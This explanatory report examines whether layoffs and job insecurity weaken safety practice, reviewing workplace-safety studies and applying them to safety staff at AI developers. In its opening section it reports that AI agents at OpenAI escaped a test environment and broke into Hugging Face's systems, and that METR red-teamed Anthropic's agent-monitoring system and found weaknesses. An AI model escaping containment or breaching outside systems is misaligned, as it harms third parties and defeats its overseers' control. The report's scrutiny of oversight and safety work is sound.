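# Do layoffs and job insecurity weaken safety practice at AI developers?

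## The question, and what the words in it mean

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to find out what dangerous things a model can do, to watch how it behaves, and to tell managers when something is wrong. These companies can lay those people off, dismiss them or move them to another team. Researchers who study factories, hospitals and airlines have long asked whether workers who fear for their jobs follow safety rules less closely and report fewer problems, and whether accidents become more common after staff cuts. These problems could also arise at AI developers, and few outsiders would be able to notice.

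Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before release, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made the first inspection from inside a developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI after AI agents there had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood could not query the model involved.

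Outside scrutiny is growing. The chief executives of both companies have since promised evaluators access like an employee's, and an Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have given METR access to their most capable internal models, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). The same paper warns that without such access, outsiders have little way to check a developer's report against anything but what the developer chooses to disclose, though it rates the incentive to mislead as weak. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that some models never leave the company and so never go through the outside testing that comes with a product launch.

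Much of the finding and reporting therefore falls to employees. Thirteen current and former staff of AI companies wrote in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that as long as governments do not oversee the companies effectively, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

### Layoff, restructuring, dismissal, departure

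A layoff ends people's jobs for business reasons, not for anything they did. Downsizing is a planned programme of layoffs. The remaining staff are the people who keep their jobs, whom the research literature calls survivors. The European Union's *Council Directive 98/59/EC* (1998) similarly defines collective redundancies as job losses for reasons "not related to the individual workers concerned". Under one of the directive's two ways of counting, at least 30 job losses within 30 days count as collective redundancies at a workplace of 300 or more people.

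A dismissal, in the narrow sense, ends one person's job for stated conduct or performance. The International Labour Organisation, the United Nations agency for work, distinguishes in its convention on ending employment between grounds based on the worker's capacity or conduct and those based on the operational requirements of the business.

The word "stated" matters because an employer's stated reason for a dismissal can be disputed. In October 2026 three former OpenAI employees who had worked on safety said that the company had used a pretext to fire them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). If the three are right, the firings were retaliation, which means punishing someone for reporting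 a problem or raising a concern. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation. The firings were not layoffs on either account, and counting them as layoffs would lead to the wrong conclusions.

Restructuring changes teams, reporting lines or duties, with or without job losses. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI disputed the report and said it had not disbanded the team. The dispute is about who does the work and who they report to. Such a change can still unsettle people. *Why do employees worry about their jobs?* (Keim, Landis and colleagues, 2014) links organisational change and unclear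 roles to greater job insecurity.

A voluntary departure is one the employee chooses. A team can lose as much knowledge from a resignation as from a layoff, but a resignation gives colleagues less reason to think their own jobs are at risk. The distinction is less clear when people resign because they expect a layoff.

Official statistics do not make all of these distinctions. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Data Definitions* puts downsizing and firings for cause in one category. The bureau counts resignations separately and leaves out transfers within a workplace. A researcher with only these figures cannot tell a layoff from a firing for cause, and will miss any restructuring in which everyone keeps a job.

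### Job insecurity

Job insecurity is a worker's perception that they may lose their job or valued features of it. *Addressing Job Insecurity in the 21st Century* (Shoss, 2018) distinguishes it from job loss because it concerns a future event that may not happen. An insecure worker does not know whether to prepare, unlike someone who already has a leaving date. The perception can also be wrong. According to OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the European Union's workplace safety agency, some employees feel safe after an announcement and then lose their jobs, while others worry without cause after the same announcement.

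Researchers divide job insecurity in several ways, and a result for one kind may not hold for another. A worker may fear losing the job itself ("quantitative" insecurity) or losing things that make it worth having ("qualitative" insecurity). *The Construct of Job Insecurity at Multiple Levels* (Sora, Höge and colleagues, 2023) lists pay, hours, colleagues and the content of the work among these things. For example, a safety researcher keeps her job but loses the work she valued if her employer moves her from testing models to improving a product.

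Believing that a loss is likely also differs from worrying about it. An engineer with three other offers may think a layoff is likely but not worry about it. Most studies measure the belief, and measure it for the job as a whole, according to *The relationship between job insecurity and employee performance*, a review of 81 studies. There is therefore less research on worry, and on the losses that a restructuring without layoffs would bring.

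A team or a whole workplace can also share the sense that jobs are at risk, which is called a "job insecurity climate". Yüce-Selvi, Sümer and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral Reactions to Job Insecurity Climate Perceptions*, measured it by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "Many people are worried about losing their jobs at my workplace". They measured individual insecurity with questions about the respondent's own job. Other researchers average the answers of all employees in an organisation and check how closely they agree. Someone who feels quite secure in an anxious team may still follow colleagues' lead on what is wise to say.

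### Safety practice

Safety practice is what people do for safety at work: following rules, reporting problems, and checking. Psychologists usually divide it into compliance and participation, and *Determinants of safety outcomes and performance* (Cornelissen, Van Hoof and De Jong, 2017) gives the usual definitions. Safety compliance means carrying out required rules and procedures. Safety participation means voluntary efforts such as helping colleagues work safely, showing initiative, and trying to make the workplace safer.

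Reporting can be required or voluntary. A nurse may have a duty to record a medication error but no duty to mention that a new form invites errors. Reports are also poor evidence of how safe a workplace is because of under-reporting, the share of accidents or problems that nobody reported. Suppose 100 problems occur in a year and staff report 40 of them, so that under-reporting is 60%. The next year, after a round of layoffs, they report 30. There could have been only 75 problems, with people as open as before, or there could have been 120, with three out of four unreported.

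Safety climate is employees' shared view of how much their organisation values safety relative to output. Cooper (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, describes such views as an indication of the true priority of safety when it competes with production or quality. A company can have excellent written safety rules and a poor safety climate if employees have seen it promote people who put output first.

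### What safety staff at an AI developer do

Much of this work follows a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which test results require which safeguards or a halt to development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. A model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out an attack from start to finish on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches "High". At "Critical", it also requires them during development, and it commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

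Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Staff have to design them, run them and decide which results count as dangerous. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, the duties included working out how a model could cause harm, running evaluations, setting risk thresholds and deciding when a release needed restrictions, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

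Other staff do adversarial testing, or red-teaming, which means attacking a model or its safeguards as an enemy would. Monitoring means watching what models do once people are using them, including inside the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and to search them, with the help of AI, for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. Staff also investigate when something goes wrong. Two of the three people OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

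The results go into published safety reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for instance, treats three new models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and as below High in AI self-improvement. The results also inform advice on releasing models. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a group of internal safety leaders can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

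Safety work at AI developers depends mostly on judgement, such as whether a test was difficult enough or whether an odd result deserves another week. Very little of it involves following a simple rule like wearing a hard hat. An employee could try less hard to make a model misbehave, or put a doubt more mildly in a report, without breaking any rule. If job insecurity does affect this work, a check on whether people followed procedure could easily miss the effect.

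### The argument in six premises

The case for expecting layoffs and job insecurity to weaken safety at AI developers runs as follows:

1. People who fear for their jobs follow safety rules less closely.
2. They report fewer of the problems they see.
3. Job cuts remove people who know the system and people who check the work of others.
4. These changes lead to more harm.
5. People who do safety work at AI developers face job cuts, restructuring or fear for their jobs.
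6. Fear and job cuts act on their work as they do on work in other industries.

Each premise can fail separately. Workers who fear losing their jobs may follow the rules more closely if managers reward safe work. Shoss calls such efforts to stay employed "job preservation strategies". People may keep reporting problems because reports are anonymous, or reports may be automated. A company may cut jobs that duplicated one another. Workers may follow rules less closely without anyone being harmed, because the rule was pointless or another safeguard caught the error. Safety researchers at AI companies may be so sure of finding other work that they have little fear of being laid off.

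Layoffs and job insecurity could lead to harm in three separate ways. Staff may follow rules less closely, they may keep quiet about problems, or the organization may lose people who check its work. The argument needs only one of these to be real, but it supports a conclusion about AI only if that one raises harm, AI safety staff are exposed to layoffs or job insecurity, and the mechanism carries over to their kind of work.

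That last condition may not hold, because much safety research concerns manual workers who risk their own bodies. Cornelissen and colleagues restricted their review to construction, petrochemicals, warehouses and manufacturing. They left out aviation because it requires highly educated and trained employees, and hospitals because research there mainly concerns the safety of others. AI safety staff are also highly educated and mostly protect strangers. Evidence from aviation and hospitals may therefore fit them better than evidence from factories, but no industry is a close match.

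### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose a survey finds that workers who feel insecure in their jobs also break more safety rules. The insecurity may have led to the rule-breaking or resulted from it. Shoss distinguishes a threat to the job, whoever holds it, from a threat to the person who holds it, for example because of poor performance or a quarrel with a superior. A worker with two accidents and a written warning has good reason to feel insecure, and the poor safety record came first. A poor safety record can also come first for a whole plant, if it loses customers after a serious accident and then cuts staff.

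Something else may cause both the layoffs and the weaker safety practice. A firm that is running out of money may lay people off and also postpone maintenance, keep old machines running and press for more output. Accidents would then rise even if the layoffs had no effect on safety. An AI developer in a hurry to release a model might break up a safety team and also shorten testing, in which case fear of losing a job would not have caused the shorter tests. Temperament can also produce a correlation, since people prone to negative feelings report more job insecurity and may rate safety lower on the same questionnaire.

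Layoffs also change who is left to study. If managers keep the most careful workers, the accident rate can fall although no individual has become more careful. The number of accidents can fall because fewer people are at work, even as the rate rises. If a company goes from 50 injuries among 1,000 workers to 42 among 700, its injury rate rises from 5% to 6%.

Some research designs deal with parts of this problem. OSHwiki describes research that measured job insecurity and health at two points in time and checked which predicted the other. This helps show which came first, but a firm's finances can deteriorate over the same months and affect both. Comparing workplaces that made cuts with similar ones that didn't gives stronger evidence, especially if head office chose where to cut for reasons unrelated to safety. In a laboratory, researchers can threaten some participants, but not others, with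 the loss of a task or a reward. This establishes cause and effect, but under less realistic conditions.

Such comparisons are hard to make among AI developers, because there are few of them and they change their staff, models and safety rules in the same months. Direct evidence from them consists mostly of reported events, so a claim about them will usually rest on a documented case or an inference from another industry, and seldom on a measured effect. A documented case can establish that a company dismissed three safety researchers, but someone would have to compare the company's tests to learn whether the researchers' former colleagues then tested the next model less thoroughly.

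## Do people follow safety rules less when they may lose their jobs?

On average, people follow safety rules slightly less when they may lose their jobs, but the effect varies greatly between workplaces, and in one factory insecure workers behaved more safely. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of workers, many in manual jobs, and the rest from a few laboratory experiments. Tahira Probst, a psychologist at Washington State University, and her collaborators produced much of it.

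### Two poultry plants

In the spring and fall of 1999, Probst and Ty Brubaker surveyed 237 workers at two poultry-processing plants owned by a large American food company. At one plant, the company had laid off an entire shift, and workers expected the whole plant to close. At the other, it was replacing the swing shift, which runs into the late evening, with a night shift. People who could not work nights, such as single parents without childcare, expected to lose their jobs. The work involves sharp tools and boiling water, according to ABC News' *Downsizing Linked to Worker Injury* (2001), so shortcuts can be dangerous.

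The workers answered the first survey just after the company announced the changes, and the second six months later. Those who worried more about their jobs knew less about safety procedures, were less motivated to follow them and reported following them less. EHS Today reported that lower motivation and compliance were linked to more accidents and injuries. Insecurity was more strongly linked to knowledge and motivation than to compliance, according to *Job insecurity can have an impact on worker safety* (2001). Probst (2004), in *Safety and Insecurity*, reports the pattern in two comparisons of workers at a single point in time and in one that followed them over time.

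Both plants were cutting or reshuffling staff, so the study had no undisturbed plant for comparison. Management also expected fewer people to maintain the old level of production, and workers with more birds to process may cut corners even if they don't fear a layoff. Comparing worried workers with less worried colleagues in the same plants only partly solves this problem, because the workload may have grown most on the lines where jobs were least secure. Probst also raised the objection that a poor safety record may have made some workers feel insecure, rather than the reverse.

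### A threat made in the laboratory

To test whether job insecurity causes people to break safety rules, Probst ran an experiment, published in 2002 as *Layoffs and Tradeoffs*. She threatened some participants with layoffs and compared them with others whose positions were secure. The threatened participants broke more safety rules and did lower-quality work. Probst later said they had focused less on safety and more on production.

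Probst decided who faced the threat of a layoff, so neither a participant's earlier carelessness nor a company's failing finances could have caused it. The experiment is therefore the best evidence that the threat itself can make people break rules. It cannot show how large the effect is in a job someone has held for ten years, where the income and the danger are real.

The drop in quality may matter as much as the broken rules for work that depends on judgement, such as testing AI models. Less flexible thinking may matter too, because testers need to think of new ways to make a model misbehave. Probst, Stewart and colleagues (2007), in *Productivity, counterproductive and creativity*, threatened layoffs in an experiment with 104 undergraduates, whose average age was 30, and measured their creativity and productivity. People who believed their jobs were in danger thought less flexibly, according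 to Washington State Magazine's *Closing minds* (2009). The wider evidence on creativity is weaker, because the average link between job insecurity and lower creativity across ten samples of workers was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Why fear could lead people to break rules

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each would call for a different remedy.

Probst's original explanation was that people have limited attention, and that someone under threat will concentrate on whatever seems most urgent. In the poultry plants, that was the number of birds. Many workers told Probst that they were taking shortcuts to keep production up. The laboratory result fits this explanation, since people gave more attention to production while quality and safety both suffered. If the threat had made people give up, production should have suffered too. But the same result would appear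 if participants had attention to spare and deliberately chose what to neglect.

They might choose this way because they think output decides who stays. Probst and Brubaker (2007), in *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisory Layoff Decisions*, asked 57 people to act as supervisors and recommend which of four subordinates to lay off. The subordinates differed in how safely and how productively they worked, and the researchers varied whether the fictional company emphasised safety or production. The company's stated priority influenced the participants' recommendations. But whatever that priority was, participants predicted that upper management would end up laying off safe workers more than productive ones.

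The participants evidently doubted that a stated commitment to safety would last through a round of layoffs. Real employees may doubt it too. In Probst's 2004 survey of a manufacturing company, workers rated on a five-point scale how important various goals were to their employer. Meeting production schedules averaged 4.33, and following safety rules 3.57. An experiment by Corgnet, Hernán-Gonzalez and Rassenti shows how strongly people respond when they think their output is being judged. Participants worked under the threat of being fired until they won tenure. Once they had it, their production dropped substantially and they spent much more of their working time on leisure.

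This evidence does not directly show that workers who hold the belief will break safety rules because of it. The belief could easily arise at an AI developer if staff had seen the company keep people who helped release models and lay off people who delayed releases, but this is an inference from research in factories and laboratories.

Another explanation is that workers who fear losing their jobs excuse unsafe acts to themselves. Psychologists call this moral disengagement. People keep their moral standards but find reasons why those standards do not apply to their actions. A worker might think that nobody else follows the rule, that safety is the supervisor's responsibility, or that an employer who offers no security does not deserve extra care.

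Researchers surveyed 398 American workers in hazardous jobs twice, one month apart. The first survey measured job insecurity, and the second measured safety compliance and agreement with excuses such as "Safety checks are useless, because most machines will eventually malfunction." Workers who felt more insecure in the first survey agreed more with the excuses and reported less compliance in the second. The published coefficients imply that agreement with the excuses accounted for about two-thirds of the link between fear of losing the job and lower compliance.

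That share is probably too high. The second survey measured excuses and compliance at the same time, so some people may have broken the rules first and found the excuse afterwards. The two measures also overlap, because saying that safety checks are useless comes close to admitting to skipping them.

In the same survey, people who were more afraid of losing valued parts of their job, such as career prospects or interesting tasks, tended to comply less with safety rules a month later. The correlation (−0.29) was about as strong as the one for fear of losing the job itself (−0.27). If it reflects cause and effect, a reorganisation could weaken compliance even if everyone keeps their job.

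Stress may also cause unintended lapses, such as forgetting a step or missing a warning. In *Production Pressure, Cognitive Failures, and Injuries Under an Insecure Job Climate*, Lee, Tomas and colleagues (2023) surveyed 176 American workers who faced hazards at work. They asked how often the workers had lapses of memory, attention and action, such as forgetting what materials a task required. Workers reported far more lapses if their employer pushed hard for production (a correlation of 0.77) or if their colleagues worried about losing valued parts of their jobs (0.79). Those who reported more lapses also reported more kinds of injury.

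These correlations are extremely high for a survey like this, perhaps partly because some respondents gave similar answers to everything. Lee and colleagues asked about injuries a month after they asked about lapses, but the injury questions covered the past year, so many of the injuries could have come first. The study also gives little support to the idea that a person's own insecurity causes lapses. Insecure workers reported more lapses, but after the researchers accounted for production pressure and colleagues' worries, greater personal insecurity went with slightly fewer. Because the measures overlap so much, this reversal may be a statistical artefact.

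Other researchers study exhaustion as a possible explanation. *Job Insecurity and Safety Behaviour*, for example, examines whether insomnia and work engagement link job insecurity to safety behaviour. In a survey of 500 coal miners in China, cited in *Influencing mechanism of coal miners' safety compliance*, job insecurity was associated with emotional exhaustion and less attention to safety.

The last explanation is that people who see their employer treat colleagues unfairly may stop making an effort for it, even if they aren't afraid. Heinz, Sutter and colleagues tested this in a field experiment. After the employer treated some workers unfairly, productivity fell by 12% among workers who were not directly affected, which is close to the largest drop researchers have found among workers whose own wages were cut.

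The experiment measured output, not safety. Still, much safety work is effort that managers cannot easily demand, such as rereading a log because one line looked odd, and resentful employees seem likely to withhold such effort early. How a company handles its layoffs should therefore matter. Remaining staff do tend to react worse when they consider the layoffs unfair, distrust management or were close to the people who left. A minority work harder or feel more committed.

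Under the attention and lapse explanations, insecure staff will do worse even if they care about safety as much as ever, so a lighter workload might help more than a reminder about the rules. If staff instead follow the rules less because they correctly see that safety is a low priority for management, only a change in management's priorities would help. The studies do not show which process matters most, and several could easily operate in the same person.

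### Workplaces that take safety seriously

*Designing a Safer Workplace* (Parker, Axtell and Turner, 2001) found the opposite of the study on poultry workers. It followed 161 front-line workers at a glass manufacturer, and those who felt less secure in their jobs reported safer behaviour. The researchers had expected them to work less safely.

Probst noticed that the glass manufacturer was running safety campaigns and introducing new safety training, while the poultry company was trying to maintain production with fewer people. Probst proposed that workers who feel insecure look for clues about how to keep their jobs, and focus on safety or output depending on which their employer appears to value.

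One study surveyed 136 production workers at a manufacturing company in the Pacific Northwest about their job security, how seriously the company took safety, and their own compliance, accidents and injuries. Job insecurity had a modest negative correlation with compliance (−0.24). Among workers who thought the company took safety less seriously, the more insecure ones complied less, knew less about safety and had more near misses. These links were weaker or absent among workers who thought the company took safety seriously.

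Where workers rated the safety climate well below average, a sizeable increase in job insecurity (one standard deviation) went with an estimated drop in compliance of 0.2 to 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. Where they rated it well above average, the same increase went with a rise of about 0.1 points, which is small enough to treat as no change.

This was one survey at one company, and workers reported every measure themselves. The measures may correlate because some workers liked their employer and rated it well on everything, including safety and job security. But that would not so easily explain why insecurity mattered more among workers who thought the safety climate was weak, so this result deserves more weight than an ordinary correlation.

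General kindness from an employer may not offer the same protection. In the two-part survey on moral disengagement, the researchers also asked whether people felt supported by their organisation and their supervisor. The link between insecurity and excuses was stronger among those who felt well supported. The researchers think these people felt betrayed because they had expected loyalty and saw the threat to their jobs as breaking a bargain. A company that has long described itself as caring and mission-driven might therefore face a sharper reaction to layoffs than one from which employees expected little.

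Colleagues' fears of losing their jobs matter for safety, as do the employer's priorities. Lee and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Jiang and Probst, which found that a shared climate of job insecurity worsened the harmful effects of other work stresses on safety. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own data. Production pressure was associated with more safety lapses, and through them with more kinds of injury, in every setting, but the estimated effect was about three times as large where shared insecurity was high as where it was low. A manager who reassures one tester that her job is safe may therefore achieve little if the rest of her team expects to be laid off.

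### How large the effect is

*A Meta-Analysis of Job Insecurity and Employee Performance* (Sverke, Låstad and colleagues, 2019) covers 31 samples, with 18,680 workers in total, that measured "safety performance". This is somewhat broader than compliance, since it also includes risk-taking and other safety behaviour. Its average correlation with job insecurity was −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to −0.10). More insecure workers therefore tended to behave less safely, and chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

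The effect is nevertheless small. Differences in how insecure people feel account statistically for about 2.6% of the variation in how safely they say they work (the square of the correlation), with a range of 1% to 4.4% across the interval.

Put another way, if job insecurity and safe behaviour both follow a bell curve, about 55 of every 100 workers in the more insecure half of a workforce will be in the half that behaves less safely, compared with 45 of every 100 in the more secure half. This difference is too small to predict what a particular employee will do, but it could still matter to an organisation with thousands of workers, or to one where a single skipped check can have serious consequences.

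The correlation also varies widely between settings. After correcting for imprecise measurement, Sverke and colleagues estimated that 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.43 and 0.06. In some workplaces, people who feel less secure in their jobs behave much less safely, while in others they behave about as safely as their colleagues or slightly more so. We would expect this variation from Probst's findings on safety climate.

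Sverke and colleagues found a stronger negative correlation between job insecurity and safety in Scandinavia (−0.20) than in southern Europe (−0.05), though each figure rests on just three samples. They had predicted the reverse, because losing a job is less of a disaster in a generous welfare state. They suggest that people who are used to secure employment react more strongly when it is threatened. The correlation was −0.17, from eight samples, in a group of mostly English-speaking countries, which is the closest match to the largest American AI developers.

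Sverke and colleagues could not test whether job insecurity comes before changes in safety behaviour, because too few studies had followed that behaviour over time to compare them with one-off surveys. Their results for other kinds of behaviour were mixed. The link between insecurity and how well people did their main tasks weakened from −0.16 to −0.04 in studies that measured performance later, but the link with harmful conduct, such as theft or unjustified absence, did not shrink. Safety behaviour might follow either pattern.

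Self-reports are the other main weakness. Workers usually rated their own safety behaviour, and those who feared losing their jobs had an obvious reason to claim to follow every rule, which would make the measured link weaker than the true one. Probst similarly argues that people tend to report fewer accidents than they have had, which should weaken the correlations. But temperament also influences questionnaire answers, and this would make the link look stronger than it is. Supervisors' ratings would help. For main tasks, Sverke and colleagues found a weaker link when supervisors did the rating (−0.09, against −0.15 for self-ratings), but they had too few studies to make the same comparison for safety.

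### When insecure workers follow the rules more closely

The job-preservation hypothesis, developed by Shoss and other researchers, predicts that people who fear for their jobs will try harder to be worth keeping, so they might follow safety rules more closely. The average result is evidence against this as a general rule, but the glass factory shows that it can happen, and the participants who worked harder before they had tenure show that a threat can produce effort.

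Corgnet and colleagues explain their result by saying that workers were trying to signal how motivated they were. Effort can only send that signal if someone sees it. Insecure workers should therefore follow a safety rule more closely if they believe that the employer cares about it and that someone will notice, and they have less reason to take care over something that nobody sees.

If this hypothesis holds at AI developers, staff who fear losing their jobs would complete every required evaluation and file every form on time. But they might spend less time looking for dangers that no procedure mentions, particularly if finding one would delay a release. A company that tracked only completed evaluations would see its record improve. This is a prediction, not a measured effect, but it would be fairly easy to test by hiding known flaws in a model and counting how many the testers find.

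Job insecurity may weaken safety practice less among staff at AI developers than among poultry workers. *No security* (2002), an earlier meta-analysis, found that job insecurity had worse consequences for the behaviour of manual workers than for that of non-manual workers. However, AI testers may have less personal reason to be careful. A tester who stops a day early doesn't risk injury, as a poultry worker does by skipping a safety step, and may never learn whether there was anything left to find.

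## Do people report fewer problems when they may lose their jobs?

People probably report fewer problems when they may lose their jobs, especially minor problems that are easy to hide. Most of the evidence is about injuries, and the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

An accident record depends on how many accidents happen and on how many of them people report:

recorded accidents = true accidents × share reported

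Suppose a factory has 100 accidents in a year and workers report 60% of them, so the factory records 60. After a round of layoffs there are 120 accidents, but workers report only 40%, so the factory records 48. Recorded accidents have fallen by a fifth even though actual accidents have risen by a fifth. With reporting at 40%, the factory would record fewer accidents than before the layoffs unless it had at least 150.

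The record alone cannot reveal this, so researchers need some other evidence of the true number.

The share of workplace accidents that gets reported can be very low. In 2019, official figures for non-fatal accidents ranged from 62 per 100,000 workers in one European country to 3,425 in another, and differences in danger are unlikely to explain the whole gap. EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies workplace risks, estimates in *Very different levels of reporting of occupational injuries in Europe* (2023) that under-reporting ranges from less than 10% in some countries to almost 100% in others. Fear of losing a job can explain only part of this variation, because countries also differ in how they insure workers against accidents, and so in what a worker gains by reporting one.

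### What workers tell researchers but not their employers

To measure unreported accidents, Probst, Barbaranelli and Petitta (2013), in *The relationship between job insecurity and accident under-reporting*, surveyed 786 employees of 24 American organisations and 563 employees of 20 Italian ones, in safety-critical sectors. They asked employees how many accidents they had experienced over a year and how many they had reported to the company.

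Workers who felt secure reported nearly as many accidents as they had. In both countries, the less secure workers felt, the more accidents they left unreported. Insecure workers were also more likely to have had an accident. If job insecurity caused both differences, it would increase accidents and reduce the share reported, so a company's own records would not show at least part of the increase.

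Poor memory cannot easily explain the pattern, since secure workers forget things too. Some of it may arise because insecure workers have more accidents in total. A worker who reports nine accidents in ten will have twice as many unreported accidents if his total doubles, even though he is as open as before. Hiding an accident may also make people feel insecure, because their employer might find out. The survey cannot rule this out because it measured everything at about the same time.

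Temporary workers may respond to job insecurity differently from permanent staff. In *Moderating effects of contingent work*, Probst, Petitta and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,228 employees in Italy. Among those who felt their jobs were insecure, temporary and other contingent workers followed safety rules less closely than permanent employees but reported their accidents more accurately. Perhaps people who expect their jobs to end have less reason to protect a good record. If so, underreporting would be most common among people who still hope to stay, which after a layoff means the remaining staff.

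### Accidents that nobody can hide

Recorded workplace accidents fall in recessions. Work may actually become safer, because firms with fewer orders hire fewer inexperienced people and push their staff less hard. Or workers may keep quiet about accidents because they would struggle to find another job if they lost theirs.

Boone and van Ours (2006), in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?*, separated these explanations by comparing non-fatal accidents with fatal ones, which can't be hidden the way a strained back can. If work becomes safer in a recession, both should fall, but if workers are just reporting fewer accidents, only the non-fatal ones should appear to fall.

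In their model, a worker reports an accident if the compensation, such as paid days off to recover, is worth more to him than the job security he gives up. High unemployment makes losing a job worse, so workers stop reporting the less serious accidents, for which they would receive little compensation, and continue to report the serious ones.

Boone and van Ours tested this on 314 annual observations from 16 developed countries, allowing for each country's usual accident rate and its long-term trend. Their estimates imply that when unemployment doubles, for example from 5% to 10%, recorded non-fatal accidents fall by about 20%. Fatal accidents fall by about 2%, which is too little to distinguish from no change. They also checked whether changes in employment or hours worked could explain the result, and found no detectable effect of either.

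The comparison assumes that fatal and non-fatal accidents have similar causes, which may not be true. If people lift boxes more slowly in a recession, fewer of them will strain their backs, but this will do little to prevent deaths from falls or electrocution. Average working hours would not show such a change of pace. Still, it is difficult to explain why non-fatal accidents fell by 20% and fatal ones hardly fell at all without some change in reporting.

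Palali and van Ours (2017), in *Workplace Accidents and Workplace Safety*, made a similar comparison for 15 EU countries between 1995 and 2012, and also included road accidents. They too concluded that workers are less likely to report a non-fatal accident when unemployment is high. For Italy and Spain, they also compared workplace accidents with commuting accidents. Temporary workers may do more dangerous work, but their contracts should have little effect on the danger of their commute, so commuting accidents can help show whether they report less or simply face different risks. Palali and van Ours concluded that temporary workers were likely to under-report.

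This seems to conflict with the Italian survey, in which insecure contingent workers reported more accurately than insecure permanent staff. But the studies measured different things. Palali and van Ours used official records and did not measure how insecure workers felt, while the survey relied on workers' own accounts. The effect of a temporary contract on reporting remains uncertain.

Under-reporting can also distort figures on how serious accidents are. If people don't report minor injuries, the recorded injuries will be more severe on average. Picchio and van Ours (2016), in *Temporary Jobs and the Severity of Workplace Accidents*, found that such under-reporting explains most of why temporary workers appear to have more severe injuries.

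### Does reporting an accident put a job at risk?

In *Recessions are bad for workplace safety*, Boone, van Ours and colleagues (2011) investigated whether workers are right to think that a report will count against them, a question that national figures cannot answer. They used Austrian insurance and employment records from 2000 to 2006 for 205,170 men in manual jobs at 1,256 manufacturing firms.

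In an average month, 0.75% of the men lost their jobs. The risk was 0.15 percentage points higher for a man who had reported an accident in the previous twelve months, an increase of about a fifth. The comparison allowed for lasting differences between workers and between firms, so the increase is not simply due to careless men being more likely to lose their jobs. But an employer might let a man go because his injury made him less productive for a while, not because he reported it. The records also do not distinguish layoffs from dismissals, or from resignations by men who had no other job to go to.

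Boone and colleagues looked at whether men reported fewer accidents when their firm was cutting jobs. When the share of workers losing their jobs rose by about two percentage points, reports of moderate accidents fell by 2.1%. Severe accidents, which hospitalized, disabled or killed a worker, showed no statistically significant change. Boone and colleagues took this difference as evidence that men were hiding their moderate accidents.

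The evidence is weaker than it looks, because severe accidents are so rare that the estimate for them is very imprecise. The published figures imply that severe accidents also fell by about 2%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 4%. Severe accidents may therefore have fallen as much as moderate ones, in which case the firms may simply have become safer. The comparison across countries is more convincing on this point, because fatal accidents hardly changed in that comparison.

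Another objection is that people may report too much in good times, so that a fall in reports during a recession only removes the exaggeration. Boone and colleagues accept that their data cannot exclude this, and their theory predicts some of it. In their theory, a firm with two workers may have to cut one. If neither has reported an accident, each is equally likely to go, but if only one has, the firm cuts him, so reporting doubles his risk. When cuts are unlikely, reporting doesn't put his job at risk, and he may report even an accident he knows was a fluke, because the firm will then make his workplace safer. He may keep quiet about a hazard that will probably hurt him again if cuts are likely.

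In this model, workers with secure jobs report too many problems, and workers who may lose their jobs report too few. An unnecessary report leads the firm to spend money on a precaution it did not need, while a missing report leaves the hazard in place. If a single hazard could do great harm, a company should probably prefer too many reports to too few.

Workers might also exaggerate injuries just before a layoff. Someone who already has a leaving date no longer needs to impress the employer, and a compensation claim may be a last chance to get some money. Claims would then rise around a layoff even if work were no more dangerous. Radulescu modelled how job protection affects accident reporting and found that weaker protection could in theory lead to either more reports or fewer. The effect probably depends on whether workers still have a chance of keeping their jobs. Researchers who combine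 the months before an announcement with the months after people know who is leaving could miss both effects, because the two would partly cancel out.

### When losing a job costs less

If people keep quiet because losing their jobs would cost them a lot, they should speak up more when it would cost them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this with large increases in US unemployment benefits. For example, a worker who earns $1,000 a week and would need 20 weeks to find a new job would lose $14,000 if she were fired with benefits of $300 a week, but $12,000 if the state raised benefits to $400. The increase doesn't change how dangerous her workplace is or how well her employer tolerates complaints, but she risks less by complaining.

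Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees made more safety complaints to the regulator after unemployment benefits increased. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints were probably not all baseless. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor relations between managers and staff.

This design assumes that complaints would have followed the same trend in places that raised benefits and places that did not, had benefits stayed the same. The assumption would fail if states tended to raise benefits just as work was becoming more dangerous. But danger alone would not so easily explain why complaints rose mainly at firms where people had more reason to fear retaliation. The experiment is also unusually relevant to layoffs, because benefits affect how much people fear being out of work,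 however they lose their jobs.

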